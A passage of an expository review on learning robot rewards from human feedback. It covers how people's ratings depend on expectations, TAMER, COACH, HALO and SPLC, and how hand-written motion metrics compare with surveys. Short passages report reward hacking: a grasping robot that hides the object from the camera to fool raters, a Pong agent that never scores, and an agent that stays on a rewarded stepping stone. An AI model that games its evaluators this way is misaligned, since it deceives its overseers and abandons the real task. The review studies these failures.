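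MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green ones. Participants heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, then watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog avoided the green squares but didn't take the shortest route. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first step of that round, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the ratings of the formerly bad dogs differed significantly from the others.

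MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the robot's usual behaviour. In the corridor, suppose that a collision is worth 0 to the person, a stop 1 and a smooth pass 2, and that the encounter then ends. The advantages are:

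| Action | Robot that usually collides | Robot that usually passes smoothly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Stop a metre away | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pass smoothly | +2 | 0 | +1 |

The averages rank the three actions correctly, so a model that learns 0 for stopping can still prefer a smooth pass, but only if people rate every action equally often at both stages. A robot in training stops more often early on, when stopping earns +1, and passes smoothly more often later, when people expect it and rate it 0. A model trained mostly on those ratings would rank stopping above passing.

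The results of the dog experiment only partly match the advantage. A dog whose behaviour had been alright and stayed alright was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero, yet it got the lowest average rating. The participants who rated it may have been comparing its route with the shortest one, or losing patience with it. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage.

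An algorithm can still use the formula. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, without storing any prediction of what the person will say. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The researchers compared it with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that predicts the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. They gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so TAMER had lowered its prediction of the feedback for staying still.

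Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour. They proved that a modified version converges whether people's feedback expresses reward, the correct action or advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any signal relative to the learner's current ability, whether or not it comes from a person, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

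The premise rules out only a fixed function of situation and action. A function that also takes the robot's recent behaviour as an input could predict both the +1 and the −1.

### What people use a reward button for

People also use feedback for purposes that learning theory doesn't allow for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Players could only send scores between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to attach a score to it. The instructions described the scores as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them as rewards for what Sophie had just done. But 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had achieved nothing by leaving it there, so they were probably telling the robot to pick it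 up next.

On average, 69.8% of a player's scores were positive. Most players gave mostly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Players also gave more scores per action as training went on, because they could see that their feedback was helping, but the algorithm benefits more from early rewards. Although this feedback broke the theory's assumptions, it was good enough for 17 of the 18 players to teach Sophie the task.

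Picking up the bowl is a step towards the cake, but rewarding such a step can lead to very bad behaviour, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their example has a waiting state worth 0 per step, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large number, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state for an average of, say, 100 steps. An agent that keeps heading for the goal earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

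Now suppose a person scores the stepping stone +1 instead of −1 because they are pleased to see the agent on its way. Going for the goal then earns 21 points every 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Similarly, people might praise a robot for waiting at a doorway because they expect it to come through after them, and the robot might learn to stay at the door.

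Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of people's feedback have to be personal, because expertise and personality affect what someone can judge; contextual, because a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than a smartphone user would; and dynamic, because people learn and get tired during a session. (The title refers to the exponential formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses for two options.) They welcome the scripted teachers of Lee and colleagues as a step forward, but object that the teachers' mistakes aren't based on research on human biases. Their position paper lists 18 open questions and reports no experiments, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. They make a case for studying people more closely, but leave open whether anyone can fit such a model from the amount of feedback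 a robot is likely to get.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to keep one fixed reward function while people's feedback varies. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. To use the idea, a designer has to specify the set C of options the person had, and a mapping ψ from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. If r is the reward the person has in mind, then

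P(person chooses c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β is again how reliably the person picks the better one. If the options are two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The same formula covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Pressing a robot's off button counts as choosing the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and not pressing it counts as choosing the path the robot was about to take. A press is therefore evidence that standing still was better. Praise (+1) counts as choosing what the robot did, and criticism (−1) counts as choosing what the person expected it to do. Jeon and colleagues interpreted praise and criticism this way because experiments had shown that people judge robots relative to their expectations.

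This explains both answers in the corridor. With the same values as before and β = 1, the reward for stopping is 1 in both cases, and only the person's expectation differs. A person who expects a collision and sees the robot stop gives +1 with probability exp(1)/(exp(1) + exp(0)), about 0.73. A person who expects a smooth pass and sees the robot stop gives +1 with probability exp(1)/(exp(1) + exp(2)), about 0.27.

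The robot can then learn from the two answers together. Suppose it starts out treating two possibilities as equally likely: people value a smooth pass at 2 and a stop at 1, or the reverse. The probability of a +1 followed by a −1 is 0.73 × 0.73, about 0.53, in the first case and 0.88 × 0.27, about 0.24, in the second. The robot should now be 69% confident that people prefer the smooth pass, whereas the simple model averaged the same two answers to 0.

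The weak point is that the robot can't observe what a person expected. If it wrongly assumes that someone expected a collision, it will take their −1 for stopping as evidence that they would rather have been hit. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

The formula may also use the wrong quantity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, fits people's comparisons better than one based on total reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and one clip shows it taking two steps towards its destination while another shows it taking two steps into a dead end. Both clips total −2, so a model based on total reward predicts an even split, but most people would presumably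 prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips. Total reward remains in use partly because it is simpler, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. The regret model still treats people's choices as noisy.

### Fitting the noise level to real people

Researchers have often set β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) measured it instead. They told people which reward to use, such as how much each colour of square on a grid is worth, and asked for feedback based on it. They picked the β that made this feedback most probable and used it to interpret feedback when the reward was unknown.

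In simulations with very noisy raters, the fitted β worked much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person mistakenly picks an option worth 1 less than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5. An algorithm that assumes a very reliable rater may therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. If β is too low, the algorithm is only more cautious than necessary.

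Fitting β also helped with some simulated biases that aren't random noise, such as short-sightedness, but not when the simulated person was too optimistic about outcomes. In a study with seven real users, the fitted β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where users were already close to perfect. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Because the study was small and used a grid, it shows that the method can work with real feedback, but not how well it would work in a hallway.

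Calibration is also harder when the reward is unknown. Researchers can tell someone what a red square is worth, but to calibrate ratings of politeness they would have to ask residents to judge by somebody else's taste. Comparisons alone can't separate β from the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. Ghosal and colleagues say it remains an open question how to estimate β in practice.

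Reward-rational choice is a good answer to the premise about policy-dependent feedback, provided the robot can estimate what people expected when they gave feedback. It helps less with differences between people, and Jeon and colleagues say that combining several people's preferences ethically is an open problem. The reward can also leave out things people care about. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and its reward has weights for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. No amount of feedback could teach that robot to be quiet, because its reward has no weight for noise. A learned reward, like a formula, can score situations nobody listed, but people have to supply the answers it learns from. Reward-rational choice therefore helps the case for learned models much more than the case for rules written without asking anyone.

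### Whether the answers are reliable

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the information has to come from people, and that information could still be wrong. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The raters answered honestly, and a perfect model of their answers would have made the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

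Someone who rates a delivery robot from a single camera could similarly misjudge how much room it left a pedestrian. Asking people is hard to avoid, but researchers still have to test separately whether the answers are reliable.

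## The view that a model trained on people's answers can take over

The middle view is that people may have to be asked only for a while, after which a model fitted to their answers can predict their further answers. This would help because people get tired and have to be paid, and a robot in training can use far more judgements than they could give.

Christiano and colleagues argued that paying a person to score everything a reinforcement learning system does would be far too expensive, because some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, their raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so asking fewer questions would have saved little.

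Using a model in place of some of people's feedback relies on the assumption that feedback is some function of what the person sees and what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption for the simulated rater in their maze experiments. The virtual dog experiment is evidence against the simplest form of the assumption. Still, a model that is somewhat wrong about people may be much better than no feedback at all.

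### Collecting, fitting, training and asking again

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, followed the procedure with a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles. They first collected 350 comparisons. In each one, a rater saw two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, picked the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Because the surroundings were identical, the choice had to reflect the driving.

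They then fitted a reward model to 90% of the comparisons and kept the rest to check it. For each step of a drive, a small neural network turns measurements such as progress and distance to obstacles into a reward. Adding up the steps gives each drive a total, in which later steps count for less, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two totals into a predicted choice. Training reduces the loss:

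loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice)

In the earlier hallway example, the model gave the early lane change a probability of 0.67. If the rater picks the lane change, the loss is about 0.4. If the rater picks stopping, the loss is about 1.1, and training changes the model more. A second output of the network predicts the rater's reasons, so the model learns more from each comparison. Comparisons don't determine how a drive's total reward is divided among its steps, so the researchers penalised rewards that were very large or changed sharply from one step to the next.

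Next they froze the model and trained the policy on a combined reward:

reward = task reward + λ × predicted human reward

With λ = 0.2, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The model's answers evidently helped the robot drive, but the success rate doesn't measure whether raters would prefer the result. The designers also chose the weight λ, as they did w in the two-path example.

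The last step is to ask people again where needed. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) distinguishes offline methods, which fit the model to a fixed set of judgements, from online methods, which keep collecting judgements as the policy changes. Nayak and colleagues worked offline, which is simpler but riskier. When Christiano and colleagues tried an offline method on the video game Pong, the model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

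When the researchers kept asking people questions during training, they asked less often as it went on, and the rate of answers had fallen by about half by the time the agent had taken twice as many steps. They also trained three models on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

A robot can also learn from people's corrections without a reward model. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched a sidewalk delivery robot and took over whenever it planned something unsafe or socially inappropriate. The training method treats each correction as better than what the robot had planned and makes the corrected movement more likely. This avoids errors in a reward model, but it leaves nothing that can score new behaviour when the operator is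 absent.

### TAMER and the robot Nexi

The idea of using a model's predictions in place of a trainer's answers is older than these systems. TAMER, an algorithm that picks the action it predicts the trainer will like most, dates from 2009. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal later used it to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi to move in relation to an object on the floor. The trainer moved the object and held a remote control with buttons for +1 and −1. Nexi received only the object's distance and direction, and could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Because people take a moment to react, the algorithm credited each press to what the robot had been doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

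To predict the reward for an action, the algorithm looks up earlier occasions when the robot took that action with the object in a similar position. With ten such samples, it uses the three nearest (the square root of ten, rounded down). It shrinks the feedback from more distant samples towards zero, so that one early −1 doesn't rule out an action. For example, if the three nearest samples for going forward have feedback of +1, +1 and −1, and lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the algorithm's scale, it multiplies each feedback value by 1 minus half the distance, which gives 0.95, 0.9 and −0.8. The predicted reward is their average, 0.35, and Nexi goes forward unless another action has a higher prediction.

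The policies of Nayak and colleagues add up future rewards, but a robot using TAMER only has to choose the action with the highest predicted reward now. TAMER is based on the assumption that trainers have already considered an action's long-term effects when they press the button.

Nexi learned five behaviours this way:

- going up to the object
- stopping about two feet from it, as people do in conversation
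- turning its back on it
- turning from side to side unless the object was in front of it
- moving away when the object came up behind it

The robot Nexi used the same algorithm each time, and only the trainer's behaviour changed. The first round took 27 minutes of active training, and the others took less than ten minutes each. A button switched learning off, after which Nexi acted on the model alone. Each action lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so a trainer who had to judge every action would make more than 11,000 judgements in an eight-hour day and could do little else.

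However, the only trainer was Knox, who knew the algorithm and had decided beforehand what each behaviour should look like. The experiment is good evidence that a model can quickly learn what one expert wants, but it didn't test whether the model could predict what anyone else wants. Even Knox had failed sessions, most often because the cameras lost track of the object without him noticing, so he was giving feedback on a scene the robot no longer perceived. Knox and colleagues fixed this with an alarm.

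### HALO: five questions and a formula

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, built a reward model for a robot that steers by a colour camera. They started with recordings of people driving robots around a university campus and labelled about 107,000 frames. They added 33,000 frames of their own, largely from drives cut short before the robot would have hit something or behaved unsafely. For each frame, a rater answered five questions with yes or no:

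1. Can the robot turn left?
2. Can it turn right?
3. Can it decelerate?
4. Can it accelerate?
5. Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

Raters could keep the same answers until the scene changed, for example when a pedestrian appeared. The first four questions are about what the robot can do, and only the fifth has raters judge how well it is doing. A rater could truthfully answer that the robot can turn left even if a pedestrian would much prefer that it didn't.

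The system then considers 25 candidate actions, which combine five speeds with five turning rates. It takes the driver's action as a reference, unless the rater reported danger. In that case it substitutes a corrective action, typically slower and with a sharp turn. Each candidate gets a score that falls with its distance from the reference. For speed, with v* as the reference, the score is

P(v) = exp(−|v − v*|/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all five speeds)

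The formula for turning has the same form, and multiplying the two scores gives the score of the whole action. The raters' answers set τ, the "temperature", which spreads the scores out when it is high and concentrates them near the reference when it is low. If the rater prefers one direction, the designers' rule sets τ so that this direction gets at least 95% of the total. With a single τ, the formula gives equal steps to either side the same score, so the rule seems to require a different τ on each side.

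For example, suppose the driver went straight and the rater said that the robot can turn left but not right. Let the turning rates be 0.25 apart, with τ = 0.5 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The scores are then:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Sharp left | 0.18 |
| Slight left | 0.29 |
| Straight | 0.48 |
| Slight right | 0.04 |
| Sharp right | 0.003 |

The two right turns share about 4%, as the rule requires. The rater said only that left was possible and right was not. The ranking of a slight left above a sharp left, and the size of the gap between them, come from the formula.

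Another formula multiplies the scores by 1 plus the number of yes answers to the first four questions. If the rater reported danger, the multiplier is instead −1 divided by that sum. Taken literally, a negative multiplier would reverse the order, so the designers' rule that the reference action always ranks first has to override it.

The resulting ranking trains the reward model, which is a neural network that takes the camera image and a candidate action and returns a number. The training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all 25 actions, then the best of the remaining 24, and so on. The probability of choosing an action at any stage is

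exp(its reward) / (sum of exp(reward) over the actions still left)

and the probability of the ranking is the product of these. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model expects to see them in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, about 0.49. With two actions this is the Bradley-Terry model. One ranking of 25 actions replaces 300 pairwise comparisons, which nobody could make for every frame.

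The reward model takes no account of where the robot is going. To train a policy, Seneviratne and colleagues therefore kept two hand-written terms:

reward = −(1/5 × distance to goal + heading error) + 1/5 × learned reward

So the final signal has several sources:

| Part of the signal | Source |
|---|---|
| Action that ranks first | The driver, or a correction after the rater reports danger |
| Which turns and speed changes are possible, and whether there is danger | The raters |
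| Order of the other 24 actions | The designers' formula, adjusted by the raters' answers |
| Distance to goal, heading and all weights | The designers |

Seneviratne and colleagues write that "we manually annotated" the campus scenes, which suggests that the raters were the researchers themselves.

They tested HALO on a wheeled robot at a crosswalk, on a dimly lit pavement and in a hallway with glass walls, running each method ten times in each place. They report a success rate at least 33.3% higher than earlier camera-based methods, paths 12.9% shorter and a 26.6% smaller distance from a human driver's path. The success figure matches the crosswalk result, where HALO succeeded eight times out of ten and the rival method VANP six, a gap that could easily be chance. The figures also mix two versions of HALO. The success and path-length figures match a policy trained on the learned reward.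 The 26.6% figure matches a conventional planner with the learned reward added, which succeeded seven times and took slightly longer paths than VANP.

A comparison with a hand-written reward is more convincing. With the same training algorithm, the policy trained on HALO's reward succeeded in 25 of 30 runs and the policy trained on the hand-written reward succeeded in 6. That difference is too large to be luck. But the driver's action normally ranks first, so the improvement might come mostly from imitating good drivers rather than from the five questions. Training the same model without the raters' answers would help settle this. A conventional planner with a laser scanner and no learning succeeded eight times at the crosswalk and ten times on the dark pavement, but it failed every time in the hallway because the scanner didn't detect the glass.

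None of these measures records a pedestrian's opinion. HALO is therefore weak evidence that the model can answer for the people the robot passes, though it is good evidence that a few quick answers, combined with recorded driving and a formula, can produce a useful reward for navigation. The model's performance also varies between saved versions. Seneviratne and colleagues found that one version might be great outdoors while another was better at avoiding people indoors.

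### Labels from people and labels from a rule

FAPL and SPLC are both systems for moving robots through crowds. Their papers both have "preference learning" in the title, but only FAPL learned from labels that people gave, while SPLC used labels generated by a rule.

*Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) describes FAPL, a method that trains a reward model on people's comparisons of robot behaviour. The researchers recruited ten students and professionals in robotics, who made 1,500 comparisons between clips of simulated driving, each about 15 seconds long. The researchers had first steered the robot through 500 demonstrations and let it explore unfamiliar situations. Raters compared clips from both sources, so they could also reject a bad demonstration. The system selected the pairs for which its predictions were least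 certain. Each time the reward model changed, it rescored all the robot's stored experience, which would have been impractical for a person.

In simulations with 15 pedestrians, the FAPL robot was too close to someone 4.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the best robot trained on a hand-written reward. But the comparison favoured FAPL, because the hand-written reward penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, while the test counted anything below 0.3 metres as too close. A robot that passed people at 0.25 metres lost no reward in training but was counted as too close in the test.

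Wang and colleagues also had ten people walk around a real robot without knowing which model controlled it. Participants who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated FAPL as more comfortable and natural than the hand-written reward. They also preferred it to a version trained on the same number of comparisons but without the demonstrations and exploration. One liked that it "turned right to give me enough space". This is the right kind of test because it checks a learned model against new answers from people who met the robot. But it was small, and a safety rule that stopped the robot whenever it tried to turn by more than 90 degrees may have caused some of the sudden stops that annoyed people in the other versions.

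Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, asked nobody. Their program compares two stretches of simulated driving and produces a label, which is the probability that the first is better. If only one stretch contains a collision, the other wins with a label of 0.9. Otherwise the stretch that makes more progress towards the goal wins, and if that is the first one its label is 0.7 − α, where

α = 0.1 × tanh(extra time spent dangerously close to people / largest such difference in the data)

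The fraction is at most 1 and tanh(1) is about 0.76, so α never exceeds 0.076 and the winner's label never falls below 0.62. The stretch in which the robot gains even one centimetre more therefore wins, even if the robot spent all of that stretch dangerously close to someone and none of the other; closeness only makes the win less certain. The rule therefore fixes the trade-off between speed and politeness, largely in favour of speed.

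Chen and colleagues chose a rule because human labels are expensive and because, in their view, raters' subjectivity biases the reward. The worry about subjectivity is reasonable if the aim is to avoid collisions, which a program can detect more reliably than a tired rater. But if the aim is comfort, researchers need to measure the raters' subjective judgement.

In 500 simulated tests with each of three training algorithms, robots trained with SPLC reached the goal 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of the time. Robots trained with a reward learned from human labels reached it 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2% of the time. But the tests measured success, collisions, timeouts and travel time, and the rule that produced SPLC's labels rewards avoiding collisions and making progress. The human raters may have cared about other things that the tests didn't measure. The results support SPLC as a way to train a robot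 to arrive safely, but they can't show that it makes the robot more polite.

A rule can still be the right teacher when researchers are testing the learning algorithm itself. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses simulated crowds and synthetic teachers with known weights for things like progress, collisions and making pedestrians change course. Some teachers weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, and others distort the probabilities as people often do. The algorithm recovered the teacher's reward function better when it assumed the same attitude to risk as the teacher. As Lee and colleagues point out, researchers have no access to a real person's reward function, so they couldn't have measured that accuracy directly with people. The experiment doesn't show which attitude to risk pedestrians have.

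Readers of work on "preference learning" therefore have to check who or what gave the labels. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists preference-learning papers by whether people other than each paper's authors took part. Some of the studies that recruited such people had only four or five. He and colleagues tuned their sidewalk robot on both corrections from human operators and simulated corrections from a path planner.

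### How human-robot studies collect feedback

For their scoping review, Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies in which people helped train a robot and researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robot. They excluded studies that used only simulated feedback, so the review can't show how common labels like SPLC's are.

Comparisons and ratings each appear in seven of the 20 studies, and people often give them by clicking on a screen. Other studies use corrections, demonstrations, speech, cameras or brain signals. Using signals that people don't give deliberately can save them effort, but these signals need more processing before they become a reward. Coroiu and colleagues warn that this extra processing makes it harder to tell what shaped the final reward.

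Researchers in these studies commonly train the robot in simulation first, in some cases with synthetic feedback, and then fine-tune it with feedback from real people. This gives raters sensible behavior to judge from the start. But Coroiu and colleagues note that the earlier training also shapes how people respond later, so assumptions built into the synthetic feedback can affect the human feedback that is supposed to correct them.

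Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the five larger ones didn't recruit people representative of the robot's intended users. Eight studies counted the answers people gave, but only one measured trust in the robot and only one measured whether people felt safe.

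## Whether hand-written measures of robot motion agree with people's ratings

Researchers can test whether written rules are enough by comparing the scores they give robot runs with people's ratings. If formulas for distance, speed and the like already give high scores to the runs that people like, asking people adds little. Otherwise, a robot can score well and still annoy the people it passes.

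Francis and colleagues distinguish three ways to score a finished run. Surveyed metrics are ratings from people, hand-written metrics are formulas such as the closest distance to a person, and learned metrics are scores from learned feedback models. They treat the answers of people who experienced the encounter as the gold standard, and the other two as substitutes that take fewer resources. They found no convincing way to tell which substitute is best, and suggested collecting hand-written metrics and ratings for the same runs to see how well they correlate.

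### Twenty-four runs and seventy raters

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written measures of robot motion with people's ratings. They used a small wheeled robot in a four-by-five-metre laboratory, where cameras tracked the robot and the people around it. They staged eight scenarios: passing someone in a corridor, overtaking, three kinds of crossing, a blind turn into a narrow passage, a mixed scene with three people, and a curious person repeatedly getting in the robot's way. They ran each scenario three times, with different controller settings that they expected to make the robot's behaviour range from inconsiderate to considerate.

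The researchers showed 70 people in Italy, Spain and France overhead animations of the 24 runs. Participants rated the robot on five-point scales for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and "avoidance foresight" (whether it adjusted its path early enough to avoid people). Their scores differed significantly between the three runs of every scenario, so they could tell the runs apart.

The researchers also scored each run with eleven formulas:

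- time to the goal, path length, average speed and total change of heading
- the average closest distance to a person
- the share of time the robot spent in each of Hall's four zones
- "social work", which adds up the forces that the social force model assigns to the encounter, both in total and per second

They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar scores, to sort the runs once by the four human ratings and once by the formulas. The human ratings separated most cleanly into two groups, so they tested whether sorting by the formulas put the same runs together.

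### The adjusted Rand index

The Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same runs match. It is the share of all pairs of runs on which the groupings agree, meaning that both put the two runs in the same group or both put them in different groups. With 24 runs, there are 276 pairs.

Unrelated groupings agree on many pairs by luck, however. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) has an example with a Rand index of 0.677, which looks like good agreement but is about what chance would produce. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

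adjusted index = (index − index expected by chance) / (maximum index − index expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. Suppose the raters and the formulas each split the runs into two groups of 12, and each of the formulas' groups contains six runs from each of the raters' groups. The groupings agree on 132 of the 276 pairs, or 0.478. Random groupings of this size agree on 0.501 on average, so the adjusted index is (0.478 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501), about −0.05. For two groups of roughly equal size, the index works out as follows:

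| Runs that the formulas put in the matching group | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| 12 of 24 | −0.05 |
| 19 of 24 | 0.31 |
| 20 of 24 | 0.42 |
| 21 of 24 | 0.54 |
| 24 of 24 | 1 |

Trepella and colleagues got an index of −0.04 with all eleven formulas, no better than chance. They then tried every possible subset, and the best one scored 0.54, which would mean about 21 matching runs if the groups were roughly equal. That subset consisted of average speed, social work per second, the closest distance, and the time spent in the intimate and personal zones.

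The formulas may still contain information about people's opinions, despite the score of −0.04. K-means counts every formula equally, so a few irrelevant ones can hide the useful ones. The scaling may also have lowered the score. The researchers gave the best run in each scenario a 1 on each formula and scaled the other two runs relative to it, but they divided the human ratings by five. If raters disliked all three runs of the narrow turn, one of those runs would still get a 1 on each formula. The formulas could therefore rank the runs correctly within every scenario and still produce a different grouping from the raters'.

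### Picking the best of 2,047

The score of 0.54 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven formulas have 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 non-empty subsets, and the researchers chose the best one using the same 24 runs on which they report its score. Each subset's score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many scores probably belongs to a subset that was lucky. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this selection-induced bias, and notes that the estimates used to make such choices can vary considerably when datasets are small.

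To estimate roughly how much luck could contribute, suppose the 24 runs were sorted into two groups by coin tosses instead of by the formulas. If it doesn't matter which group is which, the result would match the raters' grouping on at least 21 runs about once in 3,600 attempts. In 2,047 independent attempts, the chance that at least one matches on 21 or more runs is about 43%. The chance that at least one matches on 20 or more is 96%, and 20 matches give an index of about 0.42.

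The real subsets share formulas, so they tend to produce similar groupings and are not independent. The chance of reaching 0.54 by luck is therefore below 43%, though it's hard to say how far below. The usual remedy is to choose the subset on some runs and test it on others. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) warns that, without enough data, a search can return spurious subsets with a deceptively low error, and that many researchers test a subset on the same data they used to choose it. With only three runs per scenario, Trepella and colleagues had few to set aside for testing. They acknowledge that 24 runs is a small sample and offer their subset as a complement to surveys.

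Another of their results depends less on a single subset scoring well by chance. For each formula, they added up the index over all 1,024 subsets that contain it. The same five formulas had the highest totals whether the researchers sorted the runs into two groups or three: time in the intimate zone, closest distance, time in the personal zone, average speed and time to the goal. These totals still come from the same 24 runs.

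### Closeness, speed and smoothness

Trepella and colleagues also compared each formula with each rating separately. Measures of closeness matched the ratings best. The closest distance and the time spent in Hall's zones correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, while average speed correlated only with foresight. Among 44 comparisons, one or two could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the repeated result for closeness is more convincing than the single one for speed.

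Only time to the goal correlated sufficiently with people's ratings of smoothness. The researchers had expected total change of heading to do so, since a robot that keeps turning ought to look jerky. Social work, the most elaborate formula, did not correlate strongly with any rating.

Studies with people in the room have found much the same. In the hallway experiment with 32 volunteers, Jafari and colleagues measured association on a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures nonlinear relationships. Comfort had an association of 0.27 with the shortest projected time to collision (the distance to the robot divided by how fast the gap is closing), 0.22 with the closest distance, and 0.21 with the robot's speed. Its association with the sharpest curve in the robot's path was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

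A follow-up, *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), is more revealing because it compared two robots that came about equally close to people. One steered itself using a version of the social force model that includes time to collision. An operator steered the other by remote control at 1.4 metres per second. The closest distance averaged 0.99 metres for the self-steering robot and 0.95 metres for the remote-controlled one. The self-steering robot also approached more slowly and left more time before a possible collision. People rated it clearly less smooth and also less comfortable, though the difference in comfort was at the edge of statistical significance. Judging by the three measures, they should have liked it at least as much as the other robot. The researchers suspect that smoothness explains the difference in comfort, but say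 that nobody yet knows which features make a robot's movement feel smooth.

In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight controllers in the same eight scenarios five times each, 320 runs in total. Thirty people who had shared the room with the robot rated it without knowing which controller was in use. In the two scenarios where the researchers compared motion measures with ratings, controllers that kept a greater distance tended to be rated safer.

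Distance told them much less about the other ratings. In one crossing scenario, a very cautious controller kept the greatest distance of the eight and got the highest safety rating, 4.1 out of 5. It also got the lowest rating for naturalness, 1.3, because it stuttered. At the narrow turn, the results for this controller and for one with no social rules at all were:

| | Cautious controller | Controller without social rules |
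|---|---|---|
| Average closest distance | 0.83 m | 0.50 m |
| Runs that reached the goal | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 1.00 | 3.90 |
| Overall rating (out of 5) | 2.38 | 3.85 |

Of the eight controllers, the cautious one kept the greatest distance and got the lowest overall rating, while the one without social rules got the highest rating. The gap in naturalness is unlikely to be due to chance. After Trepella and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences in ratings were in naturalness at the narrow turn. With five runs per combination, the study could easily have missed other differences.

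### Thousands of ratings on a slider

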